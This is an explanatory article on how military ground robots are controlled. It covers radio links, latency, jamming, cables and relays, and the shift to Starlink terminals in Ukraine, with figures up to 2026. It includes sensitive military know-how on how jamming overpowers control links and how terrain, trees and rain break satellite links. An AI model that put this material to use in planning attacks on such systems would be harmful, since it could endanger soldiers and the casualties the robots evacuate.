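# Satellite links for military ground robots, and what happens when the link is lost

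## Ground robots on radio links, up to 2022

A military ground robot, or unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), is a land vehicle with no one on board, steered by a remote operator, its own software, or both. The US military sent such robots to Iraq and Afghanistan in the early 2000s to deal with roadside bombs. Their numbers have grown greatly since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. According to the military writer Mick Ryan (2026), President Zelenskyy ordered 50,000 of them in April 2026 for Ukraine's forces, which use them to haul supplies, evacuate the wounded, lay mines and fire on Russian positions. For most of this history, a short-range radio link connected the robot to its operator, and a robot that lost the link could do little until it was restored.

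Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine bomb-disposal technician, drove a Talon every day in Afghanistan in 2013. The Talon, a small tracked robot with cameras and a gripping arm, would lose its radio link when it passed behind a building or down into a ditch. Writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, Rivero calls this "the single most common cause of mission failure for our team". When it happened, the team leader had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand, which the robot was meant to prevent.

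That is one man's recollection of one team, and he gives no counts. An earlier study, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004), partly supports him. It listed short wireless range in cities and too little wireless capacity among the common problems, though the physical failures came most often from the control system and the effectors, the parts with which a robot acts on its surroundings. Still, a US master sergeant told AFCEA, a military communications association, that well over 100 people were alive because a robot had gone forward in their place.

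### The control link

The control link is the two-way connection between robot and operator. Driving a robot over this link, by watching video and sending commands, is called teleoperation. In a typical cycle, a camera on the robot captures a frame and an onboard encoder compresses it. Raw video is far too large for a field radio to carry; even a 640 by 480 pixel picture, in 24-bit colour at 30 frames a second, takes about 221 million bits per second. The robot's radio encrypts the compressed stream and sends it to the operator's radio. The control unit, which for the Talon is the size of a suitcase, decodes and displays the video. The operator watches and moves the controls, and the unit sends that movement back as a short message. The robot's computer reads the message and runs the motors. The next frame shows the operator what the command did.

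A ground robot sends far more data to its operator than it receives. The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office, the US military office in charge of ground robots, set minimum data rates in its *UGV Interoperability Profile (IOP) Communications Profile* (2011). Video, which flows only from robot to operator, needed 1.8 megabits per second. Commands, status reports and sound, which flow both ways, needed 200 kilobits per second. A single radio carrying everything needed 2.0 megabits per second, so video took nine-tenths of the capacity. Fitting the raw video described above into 1.8 megabits per second means keeping about one bit in 120.

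Those figures are minimums, and finer work needs far more. Taurus, a two-armed bomb-disposal robot with three-dimensional high-definition cameras, needed over 16 megabits per second, according to text from the radio's maker on RoboticsTomorrow (2012). Poor video slows the work. Rivero once spent nearly forty minutes inching a Talon down a shallow ravine towards a suspected bomb, stopping every few metres to switch between four grainy camera views, none of which showed the ground directly under the tracks. Meanwhile, the rest of his team sat exposed.

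Latency, the time between an event at one end of the link and its arrival at the other, matters as much as capacity. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) explains that in teleoperation the communication channel is part of the vehicle's control loop, so any delay in the channel delays the steering. Arnis Mangolds, a vice president at the Talon's maker, Foster-Miller, told the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics in *Makers of ground robots ask for better sensors and communication links* (2004) that the delay might be a tenth of a second but was more commonly two to three seconds. At five miles an hour, or about 2.2 metres a second, a robot moves some 20 centimetres during the shorter delay and four to seven metres during the longer one before the operator sees where it was, and by then it may have passed a bomb.

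Travel time accounts for very little of this delay, since a radio wave covers a kilometre in about three microseconds. The Joint Project Office traced most of it to the encoders, encryption, and interleaving, which shuffles the data before transmission so that a burst of noise does scattered damage that the receiver can repair. Designers can also choose whether lost data is sent again. TCP, a common internet protocol, resends missing pieces, which suits file transfers. For live video the office preferred UDP, which does not resend them, because a late frame doesn't help the driver.

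A link can also fail while still carrying a signal. In *Streaming Video Modeling for Robotics Teleoperation* (2011), Bounker, Hope and colleagues simulated delay, lost data and distortion in the video from a virtual robot, and described the result as loss of vehicle control. Digital video is sharper than analogue but cuts out suddenly at the edge of range, while analogue video gets worse gradually, which gives the driver some warning. Foster-Miller put both kinds of camera on the Talon for that reason. Some later radios lower their data rate as the signal weakens, so the operator can keep driving with a coarser picture.

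When a Talon lost its link, it had little to fall back on. The first versions had satellite positioning and could follow a series of set points and avoid obstacles. Foster-Miller's engineers gradually removed these functions to make the robot simpler, cheaper and more reliable, and Mangolds said that customers typically wanted more control rather than more autonomy. That was a reasonable choice for a trip of 600 to 800 metres to a bomb and back, but he also foresaw that robots going 100 miles away, or out for a week, would need the autonomy again.

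### Why radio suits aircraft better

The Talon's battery could have carried it 20 or 30 miles, but its radio reached 800 metres. Mangolds called the radio's range the technological limit on the robot, and much of that limit comes from where the antennas are.

Radio at the frequencies that carry video travels in nearly straight lines. Over smooth ground, the maximum line-of-sight distance in kilometres between two antennas is about 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of their heights in metres. A drone at 1,000 metres can be more than 130 kilometres from an operator's antenna at 1.8 metres. If both antennas are at 1.8 metres, about the highest that is practical for a small robot and a soldier's control unit, the limit is 11 kilometres. Real ground removes most of that range. A fold in the field, a wall or a row of trees blocks or weakens the signal, and reflections from buildings arrive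 slightly out of step with the direct wave and interfere with it. High-flying drones mostly avoid these problems, as The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* pointed out.

Radio waves below about 1 gigahertz travel farther and pass better through and around obstacles, but those bands are crowded and too narrow to carry much data. Higher bands have room for video but lose range quickly once something stands in the way. The Joint Project Office listed 225 to 400 megahertz as usually used for commands and status data, with video only where extreme range or penetration justified it. By 2011 the US military was moving its ground robots towards 4,400 to 5,000 megahertz, a higher band with room for video.

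*Real-Time Digital Video Streaming at Low-VHF for Compact Autonomous Agents* (2019) describes a small ground robot that streamed live video without line of sight in the low-VHF band. Antennas normally grow as frequency falls (a quarter of a wavelength at 30 megahertz is 2.5 metres), so the system depended on a highly miniaturised one.

The operator therefore has to keep track of signal coverage as well as the visible terrain. Parasuraman, Caccamo and colleagues (2017) made this point about drivers of search-and-rescue robots in buildings, in *A New UGV Teleoperation Interface With Network Connectivity Awareness*. In 2002 the National Research Council had warned the US Army that "a robot without communications is a lost asset" and that an operator could drive a vehicle into a dead zone, or "black hole", and never get it back.

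### Jamming

Terrain can block a radio signal. Jamming is deliberate: it transmits interference so that a receiver can no longer pick out the wanted signal. A jammer close to the receiver does not need to be powerful, because in open space the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance. Doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter.

Suppose an operator transmits commands with 5 watts from 1,000 metres away, and an enemy jammer transmits with 1 watt from 100 metres away. If signal strength falls with the square of the distance, the operator's signal at the robot is proportional to 5/1,000,000 and the jammer's to 1/10,000, so the jammer's signal is twenty times stronger with a fifth of the power. If the robot drives on until the operator is 2,000 metres behind and the jammer is still 100 metres away, the jammer's signal is eighty times stronger. When both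 antennas are close to the ground, signals usually fade faster than the square of the distance, which weakens the distant operator's signal further relative to the jammer's.

A jammer drowns out signals arriving at receivers near it. If it is beside the robot, it blocks incoming commands, but the robot's video may still reach an operator a kilometre away, who can then watch but not steer. If it is near the operator, the video is lost but commands may still reach the robot. To resist jamming, designers usually run the command link on a lower frequency and a narrower channel than the video, with more signal strength in reserve. Radios can hop quickly among many frequencies, so that interference on a few of them does limited damage. The Joint Project Office also suggested switching bands, aiming the antenna's beam, or using a cable instead of radio.

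American troops first encountered jamming from their own equipment. US vehicles carried jammers to block the radio signals insurgents used to set off bombs. *Technology, Threats Accelerate Army Focus on Ground Electronic Warfare*, from the US military's news service, DVIDS, describes the effect as a protective radio bubble around a vehicle or soldier. The US Navy, which managed the programme, warned that the jammers could cause "loss of all communications" in nearby tactical radios, according to Route Fifty's *Counter-IED systems jam tactical comms in Iraq* (2007). Active radios could also make the jammers ineffective. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2009) reported that the jammers disrupted ground robots too, and put their reach at a kilometre or so, which is more than the Talon's radio range. By then the military had solved most of the serious cases, but the interference could return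 each time a jammer was adjusted to block a new kind of trigger.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

Russia ran into the same limits with a far larger machine, the Uran-9, a tracked ground robot the size of a small tank, with a 30-millimetre cannon and machine guns. Its designers meant an operator to control it from up to three kilometres away, and a team of several from up to six. Russia tested it in Syria, and in April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a senior research officer at the Russian Defence Ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, presented the results at a conference in St Petersburg.

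Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* reports Anisimov's finding that the effective control range averaged 300 to 500 metres among low-rise buildings. The testers recorded 17 losses of control lasting up to a minute, and two lasting up to an hour and a half. The vehicle also had mechanical faults, and its cannon could fire only when it stood still. Anisimov concluded that Russian combat robots of this kind could not yet do their assigned tasks in conventional combat.

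The figures come from a researcher inside the ministry that was buying the robot, who had no obvious reason to make it look worse. But they rest on a single conference paper, and Bendett (2018) qualified them with "if true" in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, an American analysis of the findings. Neither account gives the hours driven, so the nineteen losses cannot be converted into a failure rate. It is also uncertain what "loss of control" meant. Keller (2018), in *Russia's Much-Hyped Robot Tank Is Actually Steaming Hot Garbage*, took the phrase to imply that the robot stopped working, rather than that it drove or fired its cannon on its own.

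An industry source gave the defence publisher Jane's a different account, saying that the Uran-9 had "demonstrated high performance" in Syria, according to C4Defence's *Russia’s Uran-9 to be upgraded* (2018). The source also said that engineers were working to improve its range, response time and data bandwidth. These are properties of the control link, so the two accounts differ less on this point than they seem to. Russia kept the robot anyway and by 2021 had created a unit equipped with it, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside Russia’s Robot Army* (2021).

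At a range of 300 to 500 metres, the vehicle from which the crew control the robot is within reach of enemy fire, which undermines the robot's purpose of keeping people out of that fire. Anisimov advised using such robots once, against fixed and well-defended targets, with repair crews close by. He expected unmanned systems to be ineffective in combat for another ten to fifteen years, but in Ukraine they became effective sooner. The remedies he proposed included secure communication channels and navigation that works without satellite positioning.

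### Cables, relays and phone networks

Engineers knew several ways round the radio problem well before 2022, and each had its price.

The most direct alternative to a radio link is a fibre-optic cable that unwinds as the robot drives. *Covert non-line-of-sight communication links for small unmanned ground vehicles* (Burgett and McMinn, 2001) describes US Army tests of thin, expendable fibre on several vehicles. Fibre carries plenty of video, needs no line of sight, and is immune to radio jamming. Foster-Miller drove a Talon robot about four miles on a fibre cable, eight times its radio range, and could add another 500 yards by having the robot drop the empty spool, which held a wireless receiver. iRobot, which made the rival PackBot, also chose cable for bomb disposal, because a radio transmission can set off a sensitive explosive.

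A communications cable limits the robot's range to the length of the spool, adds weight and takes up space on board, and can snag or break. The National Research Council thought cables might become tangled in buildings and caves. In October 2011, the Japanese robot Quince was surveying a reactor building at the Fukushima nuclear plant, after the disaster that March, when its cable snagged. The robot was stranded on the third floor, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

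A relay receives the radio signal and sends it on, which gets it round obstacles without tying the robot to a cable. The relay can sit on a mast, a drone or another robot. Mobility Engineering's *Unmanned Ground Vehicle Communications Relays* (2015) describes a project in which robots followed a lead robot on their own and passed its signal back. The gain in range can be modest. In 2004 Mangolds estimated that a hovering drone or better antennas would extend the Talon's range from 800 metres to almost a mile, and he doubted that soldiers who already struggled to get one robot into the field would want to bring a drone as well.

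Relays also have to be in the right place at the right moment, and each is one more radio that an enemy can jam or destroy. A relay that receives and retransmits on the same channel uses that channel twice, which halves the data it can pass on. *Layer 2-based wireless relay network for robot control under non-line-of-sight environments* attributes interruptions in robot control to relay methods first developed for the wireless internet. With these methods, the control link drops for a moment each time the route changes, and control of the robot stops. A moving vehicle may not tolerate a gap that would go unnoticed when loading a web page.

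Mobile-phone networks are existing relays, with masts high enough to solve much of the line-of-sight problem. According to one vendor, they can also be fast enough for driving. Soliton Systems' *The Crucial Role of Secure Ultra Low Latency Video Streaming and Control* claims a delay of 65 milliseconds from camera to screen over a 4G network, presumably with good coverage. That is a small fraction of the delays Mangolds described in 2004. Drones had already shown that the approach could work in war. Russia's Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone can send its video over 3G and 4G networks (Palavenis 2022).

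The Orlan-10 can also carry transmitters that jam phone networks across an area. Two decades earlier, the National Research Council had identified a more basic weakness in commercial mobile networks, which let users move but depend on infrastructure that stays fixed and intact. An army cannot count on that at the front, where shelling destroys masts and cuts their power. From 2022, satellite terminals gave ground robots a network that needed no mast near the fighting.

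## Why armies put satellite terminals on ground robots, 2022 to 2025

A satellite relays signals between a robot and its operator, as a mast or relay drone does, but artillery cannot reach it in orbit. The robot needs a clear view of the sky but no clear path to its operator. Most robots driven this way use Starlink, a network that the American company SpaceX built mainly for civilian internet customers. It has around 9,000 satellites, flying at 550 to 570 kilometres, according to *Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity* (Figaro, Rossato and colleagues, 2026).

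### From the robot to the operator

The robot carries a phased array, a flat panel of many small antennas. When all the antennas transmit in step, their waves add up straight out from the panel. If the electronics shift each antenna's signal slightly relative to its neighbour's, the waves add up at an angle instead and largely cancel elsewhere. For antennas half a wavelength apart, a shift of 180° × sin θ between neighbours tilts the beam by an angle θ, so a 30-degree tilt takes a 90-degree shift, or a quarter of a wave. The panel steers reception the same way. It can therefore swing its beam almost instantly with no moving parts, which helps on a vehicle that bounces and turns.

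The terminal has to keep re-aiming its beam because a satellite 550 kilometres up travels at about 7.6 kilometres a second. A panel that lies flat and can aim up to 55 degrees from the vertical keeps that satellite in view for little more than three minutes at best. Before then the terminal switches to another satellite, which is called handover. Figaro and colleagues flew a Starlink terminal on a drone in Sicily. While the drone hovered, they recorded a jump in delay about every 13 seconds, to as much as 140 milliseconds, with occasional lost data. They attributed the jumps mainly to handovers between satellites or between two beams of the same satellite.

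The satellite sends the robot's video to a ground station, a site with antennas and an internet connection. The video then travels over ordinary internet lines to the operator's computer, and commands take the same route in reverse. SpaceX does not publish the exact routing, and newer satellites may pass data among themselves before sending it down. If the operator also uses a Starlink terminal, as people near the front often do, the data may make a second trip to orbit and back.

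### Why a low orbit shortens the delay

Satellite links are much older than Starlink, but many run through geostationary satellites, 35,786 kilometres above the equator. At that height, one orbit takes as long as one rotation of the Earth, so the satellite stays over the same spot and a dish can point at it permanently. A few such satellites cover most of the planet, whereas a low-orbit network needs thousands because each satellite covers only a small area.

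The price of the high orbit is distance. To see the result of a steering command, the operator must wait for the command to go up to the satellite and down to the robot, and for the video to go up and down again. That makes four legs, at the speed of light:

- Geostationary: 4 × 35,786 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 0.48 seconds
- Low orbit: 4 × 550 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 0.007 seconds

A robot moving at 10 kilometres an hour covers 1.3 metres during the signal delay through a geostationary satellite and 2 centimetres during the delay through a low one. Both figures assume a satellite directly overhead, which is the best case. Ukraine lies at about 48 degrees north, so a geostationary satellite is at least 38,000 kilometres away and the delay rises to 0.51 seconds. A low satellite at the edge of the panel's view is about 890 kilometres away, which gives a delay of 12 milliseconds. If the operator also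 connects by satellite, the delays double, and so do the distances the robot covers during them.

Measured delays on Starlink are longer than 7 or 12 milliseconds. Figaro and colleagues usually measured round trips of less than 50 milliseconds, and the U.S. Army Reserve gives 25 for Starshield, the US military version of the service. Scheduling, processing and routing in the network therefore account for most of the delay. Even 50 milliseconds is only about a tenth of the travel time to a geostationary satellite and back. Compressing, encrypting and decoding the video adds further delay, whatever the orbit.

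### What the satellite link offered

Range was the most obvious gain. Radio between two points on the ground reaches "just a couple of kilometers", according to Burukin, a Ukrainian developer quoted by Pultarova in *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots*. Burukin's team offers a tethered drone that lifts a repeater 150 metres and extends the range to more than 40 kilometres. Relay drones could therefore compete with satellites on range, but the enemy detects them easily, according to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri based partly on interviews with soldiers and developers.

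A satellite link lets the operator work farther from the enemy. Kostiuk and colleagues describe a "kill zone" 20 to 30 kilometres deep, in which drones spot and attack whatever moves. An operator whose radio reaches two kilometres may have to work inside that zone, and so may the crew of a relay drone. With a satellite link, the operator can work from a basement in another city. The crew can also be smaller. Oleksandr Yabchanka, who heads the robotic systems service of Ukraine's Da Vinci Wolves battalion, said in Ukrainska Pravda's *The Ukrainian military is set to receive 15,000 combat robots this year* (2025) that one armed robot needed at least four people, partly because a separate drone crew relayed the signal and watched the ground. A satellite terminal takes over the relaying, but someone still has to watch the ground.

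A ground robot needs capacity to send video, and it sends more data than it receives. Starlink offers much less capacity for sending because it serves households, which mostly receive data. Figaro and colleagues cite average speeds of about 110 megabits per second for downloads and 15 for uploads. That upload speed is still about eight times the 1.8 megabits per second that the US military set in 2011 as the minimum for a robot's video, although robots at a crowded front often get less.

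In Ukraine, the most important advantage of satellite terminals was their resistance to jamming. A satellite's signal is very weak by the time it reaches the ground, but the terminal's panel receives mainly from a narrow beam aimed at the sky and picks up much less from a jammer off to one side near the horizon. A conventional jammer must therefore be powerful and very close to the terminal, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink-enabled drones hitting the rear* (2026), and the terminal can also switch to another satellite. The protection was never complete, and by July 2026 Russia had deployed ten systems built to jam Starlink, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia has found way to jam Starlink and take down Ukraine’s drones* (2026).

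These advantages were expensive for small units. The Lowy Institute's *Drone wall, robot shield* describes cash-strapped units that had to invest in Starlink or in mesh networks, in which many radios relay each other's data, because delay and jamming made cheaper links unreliable. A new terminal made the satellite option affordable for a machine that the enemy would probably destroy.

### The Starlink Mini

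SpaceX began selling the Starlink Mini in mid-2024. The panel measures 298.5 by 259 by 38.5 millimetres, about the size of a thick laptop, and weighs 1.10 kilograms without its stand and cable, according to Starlink's *Specifications*. It draws 25 to 40 watts on average, works from -30 to 50 degrees Celsius and can steer its beam within a cone 110 degrees wide. It cost $599 at launch, Notebookcheck reported.

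The first Starlink dish was 58.9 centimetres across and weighed 7.3 kilograms, according to iFixit's *Starlink Round Dish Teardown*. Its power supply was designed for mains electricity, so a battery-powered robot needed a converter or a modified dish. The Starlink Mini accepts 12 to 48 volts of direct current, which a vehicle battery can supply, and it has an Ethernet port for the robot's computer. Some military terminals are much larger. The US Army's Satellite Transportable Terminal is about 12 feet (3.7 metres) long and needs a large vehicle or trailer to move it, according to the U.S. Army Reserve.

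The TerMIT, a tracked robot from the Ukrainian company Tencore, is one of the most popular models in the Ukrainian army. It weighs 280 kilograms, carries 300 more, runs for up to 12 hours and costs from $12,000, according to Odessa Journal's *Ukrainian Armed Forces receive TERMIT unmanned ground systems*. A Starlink Mini adds less than half a percent to its load and about 5 percent to its price, and uses between 300 and 480 watt-hours over 12 hours. Starlink expects customers to point the terminal by hand with the help of an app, which nobody can do on a moving robot. Figaro and colleagues found that the link stayed usable without any pointing while their drone flew at about 2 metres a second, but sometimes failed during fast manoeuvres. Ground robots move at about that slower speed, though over rough ground.

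### From command posts to ground robots

Ukrainian forces first used Starlink to keep their headquarters connected. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital transformation minister, asked Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, for access, and the first terminals arrived within days of the February 2022 invasion. According to Ukrainska Pravda, staff used them to correct artillery fire, run surveillance and manage operations while Russian jamming disrupted other communications.

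Engineers began thinking about fitting terminals to drones almost as soon as the first kits arrived. The developers of Nemesis, a Ukrainian bomber drone, were among the first to do so, and other teams copied them. Sea drones followed, and these uncrewed boats all but needed a satellite link because, according to Kostiuk and colleagues, relay drones could seldom cover the greater distances at sea. Ukraine used the boats to attack Russia's Black Sea Fleet from 2022, although SpaceX shut down the terminals partway through one early operation.

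Ground robots came later, probably because small robots lack the open sky and room for a larger dish that a boat has at sea, because Ukraine had few robots to equip before 2024, and because the machines were immature. Ukrainska Pravda's survey in April 2025 found 250 models registered with Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, of which 50 had clearance for military use. Only 20 to 30 percent of those 50 saw regular service at the front. Manufacturers were struggling with mud and, according to the article, even more with communications.

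By then several companies were exhibiting robots with Starlink, digital radio or fibre-optic cable. Tencore made the TerMIT modular, so that a unit could fit one or more of these links. The version that Ukraine's Defence Ministry approved for service has an optional Starlink Mini. Soldiers wanted the choice because no single link was dependable. Yabchanka said that a reliable evacuation robot must have several alternative channels. The head of the 13th Charter Brigade's ground robot department, call sign Mathematician, complained that some makers thought the basic radio link of a first-person-view (FPV) drone was enough for a robot carrying a wounded soldier, even though that link is "too easy to lose". In February 2026 Ukrainska Pravda also singled out evacuation, describing robots on Starlink that fetched the wounded from places where other networks were unavailable.

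Satellite control did not replace radio, however. Kostiuk and colleagues concluded from a December 2025 interview with a Ukrainian robot developer that most ground robots still worked within line of sight of their operators, under manual or semi-autonomous control. This is one developer's impression rather than a count, but it suggests that growth in the robot fleet does not by itself show growth in satellite control.

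### How many robots, and how many missions

Ukraine's fleet of ground robots has grown very quickly, though the early data are poor. Ukraine had planned to deliver 10,000 robots in 2024 and apparently missed that target by a wide margin. Fedorov told Reuters that December that the country had bought several thousand, according to *Ukraine to Deploy Drone Swarms and Thousands of Robotic Ground Vehicles* (Litnarovych and Frolova, 2024). The personal website *Ground Robots* lists 2,000 deliveries for the year but cites no source.

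Judging by contract values, the state seems to have bought few ground robots before 2025. Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency told Ukrainska Pravda that the defence ministry signed six contracts for them in the second half of 2024, worth about $2.4 million. That would buy about 200 machines at the TerMIT's starting price. Volunteers, private investors and soldiers' own workshops supplied much of what reached the front, so a total of around 2,000 is possible. In the first quarter of 2025 the ministry signed 31 contracts worth about $145 million, enough for about 12,000 robots at that price.

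In December 2025 the defence minister reported that the armed forces had received almost 15,000 ground robots that year, according to UNN's *3 million FPV drones delivered to the defense forces in 2025* (2025). Tencore's chief executive put the company's own deliveries at over 2,000, according to Levytska's *Ukrainian company Tencore has delivered over 2,000 ground drones to troops* (2025). In April 2026 Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced that Ukraine would contract 25,000 robots in the first half of the year. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine orders 25,000 ground robots* (2026) describes this as more than double the total for 2025, which would put that total below 12,500 rather than almost 15,000. The figures may differ because one counts deliveries and the other contracts. Either way, the fleet grew several times over in a year.

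Mission counts are better evidence of use than purchases. The Defence Ministry counted 7,511 logistics and evacuation missions in January 2026, 11,028 in April, 19,935 in July and 31,398 in October, according to Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026). That is about a thousand a day in October and about 171,000 over the ten months. The monthly count rose most in August, by about 5,200, and rose by about 2,900 in October.

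Ground robots were in demand because FPV drones, which a pilot flies into a target by watching the drone's own camera, had made it too dangerous for ordinary vehicles to carry supplies or the wounded near the front (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, 2026). Ukrainian units log each successful mission in Delta, the military's battlefield information system, and earn points to spend on equipment. The points give them a reason to record every successful mission, and perhaps to stretch the definition of success, although the ministry says it verifies the entries. The log also leaves out robots that never arrived, so it cannot provide a success rate, and the total does not separate missions by satellite from missions by radio.

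### Russia's Courier

Russia also drove ground robots by satellite. The best known of these robots is the Courier, which can carry cargo, lay mines, evacuate the wounded or attack. The state news agency TASS says the first 50 went to Russian troops in the autumn of 2024. In TASS's *Ground-based robotic systems immune to EW when controlled via satellite* (2026), published on 23 January, an operator from the 114th Separate Guards Motorized Rifle Brigade with the call sign Raccoon said that jamming was no obstacle to a Courier on satellite control: "If it's not raining, if the sky is clear, we can go anywhere."

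The claim deserves caution because it came from a serving soldier speaking to state media in wartime. But the operator's caveat about the weather makes the claim more believable than the headline does, and it matches what Ukrainian users report about clouds and rain. The operator also praised the Courier's radio, which uses a low frequency and a repeater, so satellite was evidently not the only option.

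TASS does not name the satellite network. In February 2024, according to Janes, Ukraine's military intelligence said that Russian troops' use of Starlink at the front was becoming "systemic", after intercepting radio conversations of troops setting up terminals. SpaceX does not officially offer the service in Russia. Pavel Luzin, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told Ukrainska Pravda that a network of individuals bought terminals in other countries, paid the subscriptions and sent the terminals through cities near the Russian border. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's ground drones lost Starlink* quotes the commander of Ukraine's Signum battalion as saying that, after Russian forces lost access to Starlink in early 2026, many of their ground robots had soldiers walking with them, which the commander took as a sign that the soldiers were steering by hand. This account comes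 from the opposing side, and by the commander's own count Ukrainian forces had destroyed only about two dozen Russian ground robots by then, but it suggests that at least part of Russia's robot force had depended on Starlink.

### The United States and Europe

The US military had shown long before the war that satellite control was possible. In February 2013, six years before SpaceX launched its first batch of Starlink satellites, UPI (2013) reported that Lockheed Martin's Squad Mission Support System had performed several surveillance missions with its operators 200 miles away at a US Army research centre in Warren, Michigan. The vehicle was designed to carry a squad's equipment. According to Shephard Media's *SMSS successfully operated via satellite control*, it carried a surveillance camera and a General Dynamics satellite system, and Lockheed credited the result partly to the vehicle's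 own autonomy. Both accounts rely on the manufacturer, which was trying to sell the vehicle.

The army's later work on heavier robots turned to radio. In May 2021 its engineers used Humvees at a base in New Jersey to test protected radio links for teleoperated Robotic Combat Vehicles (Douglas, 2021, *Army engineers field-test robotic combat vehicle communications*). The US was still holding trials of ground robots in 2026. The Pentagon invited companies to a joint demonstration, GroundBreaker 1, at Camp Grafton in North Dakota in mid-October of that year. The features it wanted included obstacle avoidance, mobility on all terrain and open software that works with military networks, but Harper (2026), in *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*, does not list satellite control. In December 2026 the army was planning to test supply robots for the Arctic at Camp Ripley, Minnesota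 (Peck, 2026, *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*).

Part of the American effort goes into robots that can operate without a link. Overland AI (2026), a Seattle company, installed its driving software on a prototype of ROGUE Fires, the US Marine Corps' remotely operated weapons carrier. The company says the vehicle drove over mixed terrain for several hours without human intervention, and its chief executive, Byron Boots, argues that for the Marines a loss of communications is "not an edge case". Boots's company sells an alternative to satellite links, but a force that expects a capable enemy to attack its satellites has good reason to want robots that can drive without them.

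The clearest European example is THeMIS, a tracked robot made by the Estonian company Milrem Robotics. On 12 June 2024 Milrem announced that it and the data company AEC Skyline had built Starlink into the robot to allow control "over vast distances" (*Milrem Introduces Starlink-Equipped Combat Support UGV*, 2024). Days later Milrem showed the system in Paris on a casualty-evacuation version of the robot, with the terminal at the rear. A spokesperson told Janes that the company intended to add a mechanism to raise the terminal from vertical to horizontal so that the panel would face the sky (*Eurosatory 2024 Milrem equips Starlink on THeMIS UGV*, 2024).

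## How well driving by satellite works on real ground

Satellite control removed most of the limit on how far a robot could be from its operator. The trade site Robot Today even says that range "stopped being a constraint" once the Starlink Mini became available in early 2025. But soldiers who drove the robots in 2025 and 2026 complained that the link kept breaking. Bidochko (2026) explains in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that supply and evacuation routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through the kill zone, and that one mission can need hours of uninterrupted control. A Ukrainian soldier quoted by the Lowy Institute said that his unit's TerMIT moved for 88.5 hours over 18 sorties in a month, or nearly five hours per sortie. A link that worked 99 percent of the time would still be down for about three minutes of such a sortie.

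Some links are far worse than that. Eugene, a company commander in Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade, described one case to the online journal of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). He was navigating for another unit, which relied on Starlink alone, while its robot carried a wounded soldier along 1.7 kilometres of road. The trip took two and a half hours because, he said, the connection dropped every five metres, which would mean an interruption about every 26 seconds. At a steady 10 kilometres an hour, the route takes ten minutes. "Every five metres" is surely a round figure, but the journey time alone means that the robot averaged 0.7 kilometres an hour. Eugene thought it was luck that no drone destroyed it.

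### Trees, walls, rain and vibration

Starlink terminals send at around 14 gigahertz and receive at around 11 to 12, at wavelengths of two to three centimetres. Many leaves and twigs are about that size or larger, and they hold a lot of water, so they scatter and absorb the signal. Tree trunks and walls block it almost completely.

Trees can block part of a terminal's view of the sky even when the robot is not under them. Because the Starlink Mini's beam reaches only 55 degrees from the vertical, the terminal uses the part of the sky more than 35 degrees above the horizon. A row of trees 20 metres high begins to block that part when the robot comes within 29 metres of it (20 ÷ tan 35°). At 5 metres, the trees reach 76 degrees above the horizon and leave the terminal little more than half of its view. A building of the same height has the same effect, and a street with tall buildings on both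 sides leaves only a strip of sky. If the satellite in use passes behind an obstacle, the terminal must find another in the open part of the sky.

Tree cover is the best protection from drones, but a robot under trees may lose its satellite link. The soldiers who deliver the 92nd Brigade's robots to the front try to hide their van under trees when an enemy drone spots it.

Rain weakens the signal as wet leaves do, by absorbing and scattering it, and heavy rain does more harm than cloud because raindrops are far larger than cloud droplets. Burukin, the Ukrainian developer whose team offers a relay drone as an alternative, said in *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots* that clouds, rain and tree canopy cause trouble, and that terminals tend to malfunction when a robot shakes them over rugged ground. He did not explain why shaking does this, but one reason may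 be that it tilts the beam away from the satellite. A panel as small as the Mini forms a beam roughly five degrees wide. A robot with tracks 70 centimetres apart tilts by about eight degrees when one track climbs a 10-centimetre lump, so the satellite falls outside the beam unless the terminal corrects its aim at every bump. Hours of shaking may also loosen connectors, since the terminal is a consumer product.

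### Many terminals, limited capacity

The picture can be poor even under a clear sky, because each terminal shares the satellite with others. *StarCast* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on encrypting satellite broadcasts, notes that a satellite has limited radio spectrum and a limited number of beams. Both limits matter most where many users are close together. For example, if a beam could carry 500 megabits per second up from the ground, fifty robots sending 10 megabits per second each would fill it, leaving nothing for nearby command posts and drone crews.

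The satellite network is about as crowded on the Ukrainian front as it gets anywhere. Sources with links to the defence ministry told Space.com that as many as 200,000 terminals were active in the country. According to the same article, a robot's terminal may get as little as 10 megabits per second, which makes the video poor. Andriy Dovbenko, chief executive of the Ukrainian Tech Exchange network, said that robots could therefore travel at only about 10 kilometres an hour and needed up to two hours to cross the 20-kilometre contested zone. He wanted them to reach at least 20 kilometres an hour.

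The 10-megabit figure is more than five times the minimum that the US military set for a robot's video in 2011, but the article doesn't specify whether it is an upload or download speed. If it is a download speed, and uploads are slower in the usual Starlink proportion of about 15 to 110, the robot could send only about 1.4 megabits per second, which is below the American minimum. That would explain the complaints, and it fits Bidochko's statement that Starlink's uplink is frequently too small for continuous video from combat robots, even without enemy interference. Robots with several cameras need even more capacity.

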